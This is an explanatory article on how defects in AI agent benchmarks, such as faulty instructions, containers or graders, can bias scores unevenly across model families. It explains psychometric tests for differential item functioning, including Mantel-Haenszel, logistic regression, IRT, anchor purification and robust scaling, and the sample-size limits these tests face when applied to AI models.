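# Testing whether benchmark defects bias scores differently across AI model families

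## How a benchmark score is made, and how a defect can favour one model family

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to different AI models to compare them. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and evaluators rely on them to judge whether a model is capable enough to be dangerous. But the people who write the tasks make mistakes. An instruction may leave out something the marking depends on, the computer the model works on may lack a necessary program, or a correct answer may be marked wrong. Auditors keep finding such defects, even in benchmarks that were carefully reviewed before release.

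If a defect lowered every model's score by the same number of points, comparisons between models would still be right. But if it lowers one model family's scores more than another's, the comparison is biased. A family is a group of models that share a developer or lineage, such as Claude, GPT, Gemini, Qwen or Llama. Repeating the test does not remove the bias, because the defect is present on every run. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a chapter of a textbook on measuring AI, points out that systematic error does not even out over many attempts and tasks as luck does, so scores can be highly repeatable and still wrong.

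### The parts of a task

An exam-style benchmark needs only questions and an answer key, but an agent benchmark, in which the model has to carry out work on a computer, needs much more. Terminal-Bench, a widely used agent benchmark, has 89 command-line tasks such as compiling code, training a model or configuring a server. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes each of these tasks as a timed exam with five components.

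Suppose a task asks an agent to remove duplicate rows from a shop's order file. The *instruction* is the text the agent receives, which tells it to remove the duplicates and save the result. The *environment* is a sealed-off computer with the order file and some software on it. In Terminal-Bench, this is a Docker container, which is a packaged Linux system. The *reference solution*, also known as the oracle or gold patch, is a known-correct answer, here a ten-line script. It is there to prove that the task is solvable and that the marking works, and the agent should never see it. The *grader* is code that runs after the agent stops, and here it compares the cleaned file with the correct table. The task also has *limits* on time, memory and processors. When time runs out, the grader still marks whatever the agent left behind. In the Terminal-Bench runs that Buchanan and colleagues analysed,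 11.8% of timed-out attempts passed.

A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs software outside the task that passes it the instruction, runs the commands it writes and returns the output. This software is called a scaffold, or harness. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, define it as the prompts, tools and control logic that let a model do such tasks. Anthropic makes the scaffold Claude Code, OpenAI makes Codex, and Terminal-Bench ships with a neutral one, Terminus-2. An agent is a model plus a scaffold, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that evaluating an agent measures the two working together.

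This matters more because evaluators don't all use the same scaffold. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, chooses a suitable scaffold for each new model after trying it on a small set of practice tasks. Kapoor and colleagues looked at nine agent benchmarks and found only two on which anyone had run four or more of the models in their study with the same scaffold. Evaluators often run a model with its developer's own scaffold. A Claude score and a GPT score may therefore come from different scaffolds, and a defect that interferes with one scaffold will look, on a leaderboard, like a weakness of one model family.

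### From passes to a score

Each attempt at a task is a trial, and it usually ends in a pass or a fail. Put the agents in rows and the tasks in columns, write 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the result is what Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, another chapter of the same textbook, calls the response matrix. Real ones are fairly large. The textbook lists one of 134 agents by 500 tasks for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug reports from real software projects, and one of 128 by 89 for Terminal-Bench. An invented corner of such a table might look like this, with two models from family A and two from family B:

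| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| A2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| B1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 60% |
| B2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60% |

An agent's score is the average of its row in the table. If *Y*<sub>ij</sub> is the entry for agent *i* on task *j*, and there are *M* tasks, then agent *i* scores (*Y*<sub>i1</sub> + *Y*<sub>i2</sub> + … + *Y*<sub>iM</sub>) / *M*. Since an agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, careful evaluators run several trials (METR runs six) and enter the share that passed. Some headline numbers are calculated from the same table in a different way. METR, for example, fits a curve to the chance of success against the time a human expert needs, and reports the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

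Leaderboards mostly publish only the last column of the table above. This makes defects harder to find, because an average of 60% looks the same whichever tasks went wrong. The main complaint in *Position*, a paper that calls for evaluators to release item-level data, is that many benchmark problems are impossible to diagnose from total scores. In the table, no model passes Task 4, and only family B passes Task 5. Task 4 may just be hard, and family A may really be worse at whatever Task 5 involves, but either result might also be caused by a defect.

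### Three kinds of defect

A sound task meets two conditions, which Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) call task validity and outcome validity in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. Task validity means that an agent succeeds if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader passes the agent if and only if it succeeded. The order-file task can violate these conditions in at least three places.

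A task's instruction may omit something the grader checks. If the instruction doesn't name the cleaned file but the grader opens `clean.csv`, an agent that does the work correctly and saves it as `orders_clean.csv` fails. Anthropic describes a similar fault from an audit of Terminal-Bench, where the tests assumed a particular script path that the task description left out. This can affect model families differently, because models from one developer may share file-naming habits, and those whose habit matches the name the grader uses will pass. An explicit instruction can also have uneven effects. AssistantBench, a benchmark of web errands, tells agents not to guess, and Kapoor and colleagues found that this lowered the accuracy of some models, including Claude Opus 4.1. These models gave no answer even when they had found the right information. Whether that is a defect depends on whether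 the benchmark is supposed to measure caution.

The environment may lack something the task requires. For example, the instruction may ask for a Python script when the container has no Python. Only an agent whose scaffold lets it download software can then install Python and continue. Too little memory or time is the same kind of defect. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, published a corrected version of Terminal-Bench, and Buchanan and colleagues report that one of its fixes was to install `procps`, a small package of system utilities, because the Claude Code scaffold crashed without it. An agent that did not depend on `procps` would not have been affected.

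The grader may also be wrong, either rejecting correct work or accepting bad work. A grader that compares the cleaned file with the reference output byte for byte rejects a table that has all the right rows in a different order, while one that only counts rows accepts a file of the right length filled with nonsense. Anthropic mentions a grader that marked 96.12 wrong because the answer key had 96.124991…. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent that returns nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that includes some deliberately impossible requests, and so outscores an agent built on GPT-4o. In the audits behind *Veritas* (2026), graders were more often too lenient than too strict. A lenient grader that leaves a shortcut open favours the families whose models tend to take it.

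The most suggestive report of a family effect concerns some METR tasks whose instructions conflicted with their grader. Agents were told to optimise something up to a stated score, but the grader passed only results above it. According to Anthropic, models like Claude that followed the instructions lost marks, and models that ignored the stated target did better. Anthropic makes Claude and gives no figures, so this is an anecdote from an interested party. Still, the mechanism is easy to believe, since developers usually train models to follow instructions, and a model that did so here would fail.

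These categories overlap, and auditors divide them differently. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, sort defects into instruction, environment and evaluation, much as above. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) adds a fourth category for wrong reference answers. Buchanan and colleagues put faulty instructions and faulty graders into a single category, mismatch between the two, which is sensible because changing either one can often fix the problem. For the order-file task, one could tell the agent which row order to use or make the grader ignore the order. They also have a separate category for drift, where a task worked at release but broke later because a software package or website changed. Anyone comparing defect counts between audits therefore has to check what each audit counted.

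### Losses that the responses hide, and losses that they show

How a defect distorts a comparison depends on which models it prevents from solving the task. Suppose ten of a benchmark's 100 tasks are defective, and models A and B each solve 60 of the 90 sound ones. If every defect were repaired, A would solve eight of the other ten and B would solve three, so A would lead 68 to 63 entirely because of those ten tasks.

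| | 90 sound tasks | 10 defective tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects repaired: A | 60 | 8 | 68 |
| Defects repaired: B | 60 | 3 | 63 |
| Defects stop everybody: A | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Defects stop everybody: B | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Defects stop only A's scaffold: A | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Defects stop only A's scaffold: B | 60 | 3 | 63 |

Suppose every model fails the ten tasks, say because the graders reject all correct work. Both models then score 60, and a real gap of five points disappears. The defects treat A and B identically, but A loses more points because it would otherwise have passed more of these tasks. No statistical comparison of item responses can reveal this hidden loss, however many models take part, because the ten columns contain only zeros. A grader so lenient that every model passes also hides real differences, because its column contains only ones.

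A column of zeros may still suggest that a task is broken. Anthropic advises, as a rule of thumb, that when a frontier model fails a task on every one of many trials, the task is more often broken than too hard. But zeros alone do not distinguish a broken task from a difficult one. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of METR's tasks in the range that takes a human expert 90 minutes to three hours. Even when a task is known to be broken, its zeros do not show which models would have solved a working version. Finding out requires repairing the task and running the models again, as Buchanan and colleagues did for Terminal-Bench. For two of the tasks, the original responses had contained almost no information about which agents could do them. After repair, the pass rate across all the agents tested rose from 0% to 53.3% on a task that involves outlining cells in microscope images, and from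 5% to 80% on one that asks for a single file that works as both C and Python.

Suppose instead that the ten tasks are fine except that their containers lack a package A's scaffold needs. A scores 60, B keeps its three extra passes and scores 63, and the order of the two models reverses. This time the loss is visible in the responses. A and B do equally well on the other 90 tasks, but A passes none of these ten and B passes three. Three passes are weak evidence, and an analyst would not know in advance which ten tasks to check. But if twenty models use A's scaffold and all fail the same ten tasks, while equally strong models in other scaffolds pass some of them, bad luck is no longer a plausible explanation. Psychometricians, who study how tests measure people, call such a gap between equally able groups differential item functioning.

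Many real defects fall between these two extremes. The missing file name makes most agents fail, and only the few that guess it can pass, so the column gives some information about which agents guess well but very little about which can clean a file.

Defects could lower the scores of different model families in three ways. First, every family may lose the same amount, such as four points, which leaves the gaps between them unchanged. Second, the loss may depend only on a model's ability. A strong model would then lose more than a weak one because it would have solved more of the broken tasks, but equally able models would lose the same amount regardless of family. Strong families would therefore look closer to weak ones than they are. Third, equally able models from different families may lose different amounts.

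A defect that stops only A's scaffold belongs to that last possibility, since a model of A's ability in another scaffold would lose nothing. A defect that stops every model can belong there too. For example, a model C from another family might also score 68 on the repaired benchmark, but by solving 65 of the sound tasks and three of the defective ones. When the defects stop every model, C scores 65 and A scores 60. The two models are equally able, but their scores differ by five points because of ten tasks that neither could pass, and the response matrix shows only that C did better on the other 90.

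## Statistical tests for items that treat groups differently

Educational testers faced this problem decades before anyone benchmarked a language model. For example, candidates who grew up with baseball may do better on an arithmetic question about batting averages than equally good mathematicians who didn't. This is called differential item functioning (DIF). *ETS Contributions to the Quantitative Assessment of Item, Test, and Score Fairness* (Dorans, 2013) describes the statistical checks for it that the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, has developed over several decades. The same checks work on any table of passes and failures, including a benchmark's response matrix. Stanford AIMS Lab lists DIF among four major threats to the validity of AI evaluations.

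### Equal ability, unequal chances

Write *Y* for the result on an item (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), θ for the test-taker's ability and *G* for the group it belongs to. An item is free of DIF if, at every level of ability and for every group,

P(*Y* = 1 | θ, *G*) = P(*Y* = 1 | θ).

Once you know how able a model is, learning that it's a Claude or a GPT model shouldn't change your estimate of its chance of passing the item. If it does, the item has differential item functioning (DIF).

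Impact is a difference in ability between groups, and it produces different pass rates even on a sound item. For example, weak models might pass an item half the time and strong models 90% of the time, whatever their family. If family A has 10 weak models and 30 strong ones, and family B has 30 weak and 10 strong, then on average A passes 32 times out of 40 and B passes 24 times. That gap of 20 percentage points is all impact, because models of equal ability do equally well in both families. So comparing pass rates can't show whether an item has DIF. Wallin and Huang (2026) point out in *Differential Item Functioning* that equal averages don't rule out DIF either, since a real difference in ability can hide a fault that works in the other direction.

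Psychometricians usually measure DIF in odds, the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing, so a 75% chance of passing is odds of 3. If A's odds are twice B's among both weak and strong models, the DIF is uniform. If the ratio changes with ability, the DIF is non-uniform. A missing software package might produce non-uniform DIF if the strong models in the affected family can work around the problem and the weak ones can't. Some authors reserve "non-uniform" for items where the advantage switches between groups, but Wallin and Huang's definition doesn't require a switch.

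### The Mantel-Haenszel test

The oldest of the common tests comes from biostatistics, where Mantel and Haenszel published it in 1959. The idea is to sort the test-takers into bands of similar ability, compare the groups inside each band, and then combine the comparisons. In practice the analyst usually sorts by total score, with one band for each possible score. Two broad bands are enough to show the arithmetic. Here are invented results for one item, with 40 models from each family:

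| Ability band | A passes | A fails | B passes | B fails | Odds ratio, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 3 |
| High | 18 | 2 | 12 | 8 | 6 |

In the low band, A's odds are 10/10 = 1 and B's are 5/15 = 1/3, so the ratio is 3. In the high band the odds are 9 and 1.5, and the ratio is 6. To get one figure for the item, multiply A's passes by B's failures in each band, divide by the number of models in the band, and add up the results. Then do the same with A's failures and B's passes, and divide the first total by the second:

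α = (10×15/40 + 18×8/40) / (10×5/40 + 2×12/40) = 7.35 / 1.85 ≈ 3.97.

A value of 1 would mean no DIF. Here an A model's odds of passing are about four times those of an equally able B model, so if the A model has a 50% chance of passing, the B model has about a 20% chance.

ETS converts this common odds ratio to the delta scale using Δ = −2.35 ln(α), which gives −2.35 × ln(3.97) ≈ −3.2. The minus sign means that the item favours the reference group, which the analyst chose as the standard of comparison (here A), over the other group, called the focal group. By convention, an absolute delta below 1 is negligible, one from 1 to 1.5 is moderate, and one of 1.5 or more is large, so −3.2 is a very large effect. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026) translates these cut-offs into probabilities. If the reference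 group passes half the time, the focal group passes just under 40% of the time at the moderate cut-off and about 35% at the large one.

A's higher pass count could still be luck. The test compares it with the count expected if family made no difference. In the low band, 15 of the 40 models passed and half the models are A's, so A's expected count is 7.5. In the high band it is 15, for a total of 22.5. A has 28 passes, a surplus of 5.5. A standard correction reduces the surplus by 0.5, to 5. The test statistic is the square of this number divided by the variance expected from chance alone, which is about 4.33. This gives about 5.8. Without DIF, a value at least this large would occur about 1.6% of the time.

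With thousands of test-takers, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so testers also look at the delta, which measures the size of the difference. With few test-takers, a real difference may not reach significance. Cichrová and colleagues simulated tests with known amounts of DIF, and most analyses of samples of 500 or fewer missed a true difference that was just short of moderate. No AI benchmark has anywhere near 500 independently built models.

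Some impact remains in the comparison if A's models tend to sit near the top of the low band and B's near the bottom. The method also averages over the bands, so opposite effects can cancel. An item that favoured A among weak models and B among strong ones might have a ratio near 1.

### Logistic regression

Swaminathan and Rogers proposed a more flexible test in 1990. It treats the log odds of passing as a straight-line function of ability, and lets the line differ between the groups:

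ln[P / (1 − P)] = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>θ + β<sub>2</sub>*G* + β<sub>3</sub>θ*G*.

Here θ is an observed score, *G* is 0 for family A and 1 for family B, and β<sub>1</sub> is how fast the log odds rise with ability. The group term, β<sub>2</sub>, shifts B's line up or down. The interaction term, β<sub>3</sub>, changes its slope, so B's disadvantage can grow or shrink with ability.

The analyst fits the equation with and without the extra terms and checks whether the terms improve the fit by more than chance would. If dropping both β<sub>2</sub> and β<sub>3</sub> makes the fit significantly worse, the item has some kind of DIF. If dropping β<sub>3</sub> alone makes the fit significantly worse, the DIF is non-uniform.

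For the same 80 models, with θ set to 0 for the low band and 1 for the high band, the full equation has β<sub>2</sub> = −1.10 and β<sub>3</sub> = −0.69. These coefficients give the same odds ratios as the table, with B's odds a third of A's in the low band and a sixth in the high band. The interaction, β<sub>3</sub>, has a standard error of about 1.1, so the apparent widening could easily be chance. Without the interaction, β<sub>2</sub> becomes −1.38, which means A's odds are 3.97 times B's, the same as the Mantel-Haenszel result.

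### Comparing item response curves

The two tests above use an observed score as a stand-in for ability. Item response theory (IRT) instead treats ability as unobserved, and estimates it together with the properties of the items. The simplest version is the one-parameter logistic model, closely related to the Rasch model:

P(*Y* = 1 | θ) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − b)</sup>).

The parameter *b* is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of passing. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, *a*:

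P(*Y* = 1 | θ) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(θ − b)</sup>).

An item's discrimination, *a*, is how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. A test-taker whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty passes it 73% of the time if *a* = 1 and 88% if *a* = 2. When items differ in discrimination, as the two-parameter model allows, the total score is an imperfect basis for matching because it counts every item equally, although some carry more information about ability. Under the Rasch model, where all items have the same discrimination, the total score contains all the information the responses carry about ability, so matching on it works well, provided no item has differential item functioning (DIF).

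To test for DIF, the analyst lets an item have its own curve in each family. If only the difficulties differ, the DIF is uniform, and if the discriminations differ it is non-uniform. Lord's test compares two estimated difficulties by dividing the gap between them by its standard error:

*z* = (*b*<sub>B</sub> − *b*<sub>A</sub>) / √(SE<sub>A</sub>² + SE<sub>B</sub>²).

Suppose an item's difficulty is 0.2 for family A, with a standard error of 0.25, and 1.1 for family B, with a standard error of 0.30. Then *z* = 0.9/0.39 ≈ 2.3, which is above the usual cut-off of 1.96. A likelihood-ratio test can also test for such a difference. The analyst fits the model twice, once forcing the item to have the same curve in both families and once letting the curves differ, then checks whether the second model fits better by more than chance would explain.

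Cichrová and colleagues converted the ETS cut-offs into gaps in item difficulty. For an item with a discrimination of 1, a gap of 0.43 counts as moderate and one of 0.64 as large. If the discrimination is 1.5, a gap of 0.28 counts as moderate, because the same gap changes the odds of a correct answer more when discrimination is higher.

### Measurement invariance

Benchmark users usually care more about whether the whole test can be used to compare groups than about any one item. Such comparisons require what psychometricians call measurement invariance, which means that among test-takers of equal ability, the distribution of results is the same in every group. This applies the definition of a DIF-free item to the whole test. In *A Selective Intellectual History of Differential Item Functioning Analysis*, Thissen argues that DIF research and invariance research share one underlying concept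 and differ mainly in purpose and procedure. DIF researchers go through a test item by item, while invariance researchers usually check one kind of parameter across all the items at once.

The usual tool for this is factor analysis. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, write the basic model as a straight line, which with θ for ability becomes

*X*<sub>i</sub> = α<sub>i</sub> + λ<sub>i</sub>θ + ε<sub>i</sub>.

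*X*<sub>i</sub> is the score on part *i* of the test, such as a set of debugging tasks marked out of 100. The intercept α<sub>i</sub> is the expected score of a test-taker whose ability is zero on the chosen scale, the loading λ<sub>i</sub> is how many points each additional unit of ability adds to the expected score, and ε<sub>i</sub> is everything else, including luck. In multi-group factor analysis, which Jöreskog introduced in 1971, the analyst fits this model to all the groups together, then requires more and more of its parameters to be equal across groups. If a new restriction makes the fit significantly worse, invariance fails at that level.

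| Level | What the analyst forces to be the same | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which parts of the test depend on which abilities | A set of tasks measures debugging in one family and debugging plus something else in another |
| Metric | Also the loadings | An extra unit of ability raises scores more in one family |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Equally able models from different families have different average scores |
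| Strict | Also the variance of ε | Equally able models have the same average, but one family's scores are more erratic |

The configural level has no earlier restriction to compare with, so the analyst just checks whether the same pattern fits acceptably in every group.

A comparison of averages needs scalar invariance. If μ is a family's average ability, the gap between the two families' average scores on one part of the test is

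(α<sub>A</sub> + λ<sub>A</sub>μ<sub>A</sub>) − (α<sub>B</sub> + λ<sub>B</sub>μ<sub>B</sub>).

When the loadings and intercepts are the same in both families, the difference in mean scores reduces to λ(μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>B</sub>), which depends on ability alone. Otherwise, it also depends on how the loadings or intercepts differ. Suppose the loading is 10 in both families, but the intercept is 50 for A and 45 for B because something about the tasks lowers B's scores by five points. If the families are equally able, A still scores five points higher on average. Metric invariance holds in this example but doesn't prevent the bias. Anyone who ranks model families by average score is therefore assuming scalar invariance.

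Some uses also need the strict level, such as estimating how often a model will score above a danger threshold. If two model families are equally able, the one whose scores vary more will cross a high threshold more often.

The levels of invariance also apply to pass-or-fail items, where loadings correspond to discriminations and intercepts are related to difficulties. Non-uniform DIF therefore violates metric invariance, and uniform DIF violates scalar invariance. If only a few items show DIF, the analyst can let their parameters differ between groups and hold the rest equal, which is called partial invariance. The terms "weak" and "strong" invariance can mislead because, as Thissen shows, different authors have used them for different levels.

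### Why the tests need anchor items

All these tests compare test-takers of equal ability, but nobody can observe ability directly. The analyst has to estimate it from the same items that might be faulty, and this circularity has a precise form. Let family B's log odds of passing item *j* be

*a*<sub>j</sub>θ + *d*<sub>j</sub> + δ<sub>j</sub>,

where *d*<sub>j</sub> is the item's easiness (equal to −*a*<sub>j</sub>*b*<sub>j</sub>) and δ<sub>j</sub> is the DIF, the bonus or penalty that B alone receives. Now raise the ability of every B model by some amount *c*, and lower every δ<sub>j</sub> by *a*<sub>j</sub>*c*. The log odds become

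*a*<sub>j</sub>(θ + *c*) + *d*<sub>j</sub> + (δ<sub>j</sub> − *a*<sub>j</sub>*c*) = *a*<sub>j</sub>θ + *d*<sub>j</sub> + δ<sub>j</sub>,

exactly what they were before. Both descriptions predict the same responses, so no response matrix, however large, can favour one over the other.

If a flaw in B's scaffold lowers its models' log odds of a correct answer by the same amount on every item, and the items discriminate equally well, the data will look just as they would if B's models were less able. DIF tests won't flag anything, and the whole loss will be counted as impact. Finding such a penalty requires an experiment, such as running the same models in a different scaffold.

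If the penalty falls on only some items, the analyst can solve this problem with anchors, which are items assumed to be free of DIF. Fixing δ at zero for even one item rules out every *c* except zero, so the analyst can measure the other items' DIF against that anchor. If discriminations may also differ between groups, the spacing of the ability scale is uncertain too, and the analyst has to assume that the anchor has the same discrimination, as well as the same easiness, in both groups.

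The assumption has to be right, though. Wallin and Huang give an example with five equally discriminating items, two of which favour the focal group. Call that group family B, and suppose it is exactly as able as family A. The table shows B's bonus or penalty on each item, in log odds:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | B's ability relative to A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 | 0 |
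| Item 5 taken as the anchor | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.8 |

B is no stronger than the other family, and the benchmark favours it, but an analyst who picks item 5 as the anchor concludes that B is stronger and that the benchmark is unfair to it. Both rows fit the data equally well, and they agree on the differences between items. In each row, item 5 is 0.8 more favourable to B than item 1 is. Without anchors, an analyst can therefore establish that two items treat the families differently from each other, but not which item is biased.

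The Mantel-Haenszel and logistic regression tests have the same problem when they match models on total score, because a total score treats all its items as anchors. For example, the ten tasks that stop family A's scaffold left model A on 60 and model B on 63, although they did equally well on the sound tasks. An analyst matching on total score would compare A with B-family models that scored 60, which are slightly weaker and solve perhaps 57 of the 90 sound tasks. A would then seem to have an unfair advantage on the sound tasks. Analysts often leave the item under test out of the total, but this removes only a tenth of the bias.

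### Purifying the anchors

Sometimes an analyst has outside grounds, such as a careful audit, for trusting certain items as anchors. More often the anchors have to come from the data, traditionally through purification. The analyst first matches test-takers on their scores across all items and tests each item for DIF. The analyst then drops any flagged items from the matching score, recalculates it, and tests every item again, repeating until the set of anchors stops changing.

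In the example above, the first round would probably flag the ten tasks that stop A's scaffold, given enough models. Without those tasks, both models score 60 out of 90, so they count as equally able and A's apparent advantage on the sound tasks disappears.

Purification works here because only a tenth of the tasks are faulty. If many items are biased in the same direction, the initial scores can be so far off that the procedure mistakes sound items for faulty ones and vice versa. Halpin (2024), in *Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling*, reports that two-stage purification stops controlling false positives once about a quarter of the items are biased the same way. Wallin and Huang add that the procedure can settle on a stable set of anchors that still contains faulty items. This is a concern for agent benchmarks because a clash between one scaffold and a standard container could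 put the same model family at a disadvantage on many tasks.

Using more anchors puts the groups on a common scale more precisely but raises the risk of including a faulty item, so the choice is worth checking with a second method. For example, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) selects anchors for an AI safety evaluation with Lord's test, then checks them with Mantel-Haenszel and logistic regression.

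### Correcting for many tests

An analyst who tests every item will flag some by chance. If no task had differential item functioning (DIF), testing Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks at the usual 5% level would still produce four or five false flags on average, and the chance of at least one would be 99% if the tests were independent. The testing organisation ACT had the same problem in its simulations for *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*. When only about 5% of a test's items are flagged, a sizeable share of the flags may be false positives.

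The strictest common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 89 tasks, an item would be flagged only if its p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if the item has no DIF, were below about 0.0006. The item in the Mantel-Haenszel example had a p-value of 0.016, so it would not be flagged, even though the odds differed by a factor of four.

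The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni because it limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false, rather than the chance of even one false flag. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*-th one with *k* × 0.05/*m*, where *m* is the number of tests. The analyst then finds the last p-value at or below its limit and flags that item and all those before it.

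Suppose four of ten items have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.03, and the other six are above 0.1. The analyst would flag four items with no correction and one with Bonferroni. Under this procedure, the first four limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020, so the analyst flags three. *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* (2026) applies the same procedure to a 30-question physics test, comparing 4,750 students in the United States with 1,016 in South Africa.

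Contaminated anchors produce p-values that are too small for sound items, and neither correction fixes this. Even after a successful purification, the usual calculations treat the anchors as known in advance, although the analyst chose them using the same data. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, criticise purification for this, along with newer methods that estimate all the DIF effects at once and shrink the small ones to zero.

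### Doing without chosen anchors

Chen and colleagues choose the value of *c* that minimizes the total absolute DIF. For Wallin and Huang's five items, this total is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 under the true description and 2.6 under the one anchored on item 5. No other shift gives a total below 1.4, so the method recovers the true description. With equally discriminating items, it always does so if more than half of them are free of DIF. The method also gives valid p-values, which an analyst can correct for the number of tests.

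Halpin's method, robust scaling, treats faulty items as outliers. The analyst first fits an IRT model to each group separately. Each item then supplies its own estimate of the ability gap between the groups:

*Y*<sub>i</sub> = (*d*<sub>1i</sub> − *d*<sub>0i</sub>) / *a*<sub>1i</sub>,

where *d* is the item's easiness, *a* is its discrimination, and 0 and 1 stand for the two groups. Items without DIF should all give roughly the same answer, so an item whose answer is far from the rest is suspect.

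The next step is to find the centre of these estimates while limiting the influence of outliers. Suppose five equally precise items give gaps of 0.05, −0.05, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.80, and the true gap is zero. Their plain average is 0.30. Robust scaling can start with the median, 0.10, as the centre and weight each item by its distance from it. The weight is 1 at the centre, falls smoothly to 0 at a cut-off, and is 0 beyond that. If the cut-off is 0.4, the last two items get no weight, and the weighted average of the other three is 0.04. After a few more rounds of weighting and averaging, the estimate settles at about 0.03. The analyst flags the items that end up with zero weight. The full method gives each item its own cut-off, based on how precisely its parameters are known and the false positive rate the analyst will accept.

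Halpin proves that the estimate's error stays bounded as long as fewer than half the items have DIF. No method could do much better from the responses alone. If exactly half the items favour B by the same amount, the responses are equally consistent with B being more able and the other half being unfair to it, and neither half is a majority that could decide between the two explanations.

Halpin also tested robust scaling in simulations of 16-item tests with 500 people in each group, making some items harder for one group, all by the same amount. Robust scaling kept false positives at an acceptable level until seven of the 16 items were biased, while the Mantel-Haenszel and likelihood-ratio tests got steadily worse as biased items were added. But when only one item was biased, robust scaling was usually less likely than the likelihood-ratio test to detect it. Halpin advises against using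 robust scaling to look for differences in item discrimination with fewer than 350 people per group.

The choice of method can change which items are flagged in real data. Halpin compared how caregivers in Fiji and Vietnam answered ten survey questions about young children's learning. The likelihood-ratio test with purification flagged all ten questions, while robust scaling flagged seven.

A list of flagged items isn't enough to tell whether the comparison between groups is wrong. Items that favour opposite groups can cancel out in the total, and many small effects in the same direction can add up to a big one. Halpin therefore proposes estimating the ability gap twice, once with all items weighted equally and once with the suspect items weighted down (*Differential test functioning via robust scaling*, 2024). In the five-item example, the two estimates are 0.30 and 0.03, so nearly all of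 B's apparent lead comes from two items.

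## What changes when the test-takers are AI models

Psychometricians built these methods for exams that large numbers of unrelated people take. Halpin's simulations had 500 people in each group, and the analysis of the physics test included 5,766 students. A benchmark usually has results for a few dozen to a couple of hundred models, and many of those models are closely related. The formulas still produce an answer on such data, but some of their assumptions fail, so the p-values can be badly wrong.

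### How big a gap a few dozen models can reveal

One comparison on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, had 21 models in one family and 11 in the other. Call them A and B, and suppose they are equally able, so that no matching is necessary. If about half of all models pass an item, each result has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the standard error of the difference between the two pass rates is

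√(0.25/21 + 0.25/11) ≈ 0.186,

or about 19 percentage points. A single test at the 5% level needs a gap of 1.96 standard errors, which is about 36 points. If 14 of A's 21 models passed and only 3 of B's 11, that would be enough.

An analyst who tests 400 items and applies the Bonferroni correction needs a p-value below 0.000125. That requires a gap of 3.84 standard errors, or about 70 percentage points. A result of 17 out of 21 against 1 out of 11 would only just meet that threshold.

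These thresholds apply to the observed gap, so a test would miss a true gap exactly at the threshold about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true gap has to be roughly 50 points for a single test and 80 points with the correction. At this pass rate, the ETS cut-off for large differential item functioning (DIF) is a gap of only about 15 points. An 80% chance of detecting a gap that size would take about 170 models in each family for one item, and about 460 with a correction for 400 items.

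Adding models to the larger family doesn't reduce the standard error much. With 11 B models and unlimited A models, it is still 15 points. The same limit applies when the larger group is human, as it can be when Zeinfeld, Faktor and colleagues compare chatbots with human learners in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*.

The tests are weaker still on very easy and very hard items. Suppose 30 of the 32 models pass an item and both failures come from B. That is the strongest evidence against B that two failures can give, but it would happen by chance 11% of the time. With the correction for 400 items, an exact test can't flag any item that fewer than seven models fail or fewer than seven pass. Such items are common on benchmarks that the best models have nearly mastered. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025), which analysed 41,871 items from 11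 benchmarks, reports saturation and poor separation among the top models. A defect that makes most models fail an item also makes that item harder to test, because few models pass it.

### More runs are not more models

Running each model several times seems like an easy way to get more data. It does average out run-to-run luck, but the models in a family also differ from one another in how likely they are to pass. Let τ² be the variance between models in that chance, and σ² the average run-to-run variance for one model. With *n* models and *k* runs of each, the variance of the family's average pass rate is

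τ²/*n* + σ²/(*nk*).

More runs shrink only the second term. If half of the total variance of 0.25 comes from each source, the HarmBench group sizes give these results:

| Data | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for one test |
|---|---|---|
| 32 models, one run each | 19 points | 36 points |
| 32 models, six runs each | 14 points | 28 points |
| 32 models, unlimited runs | 13 points | 26 points |
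| 64 models, one run each | 13 points | 26 points |
| 320 models, one run each | 6 points | 12 points |

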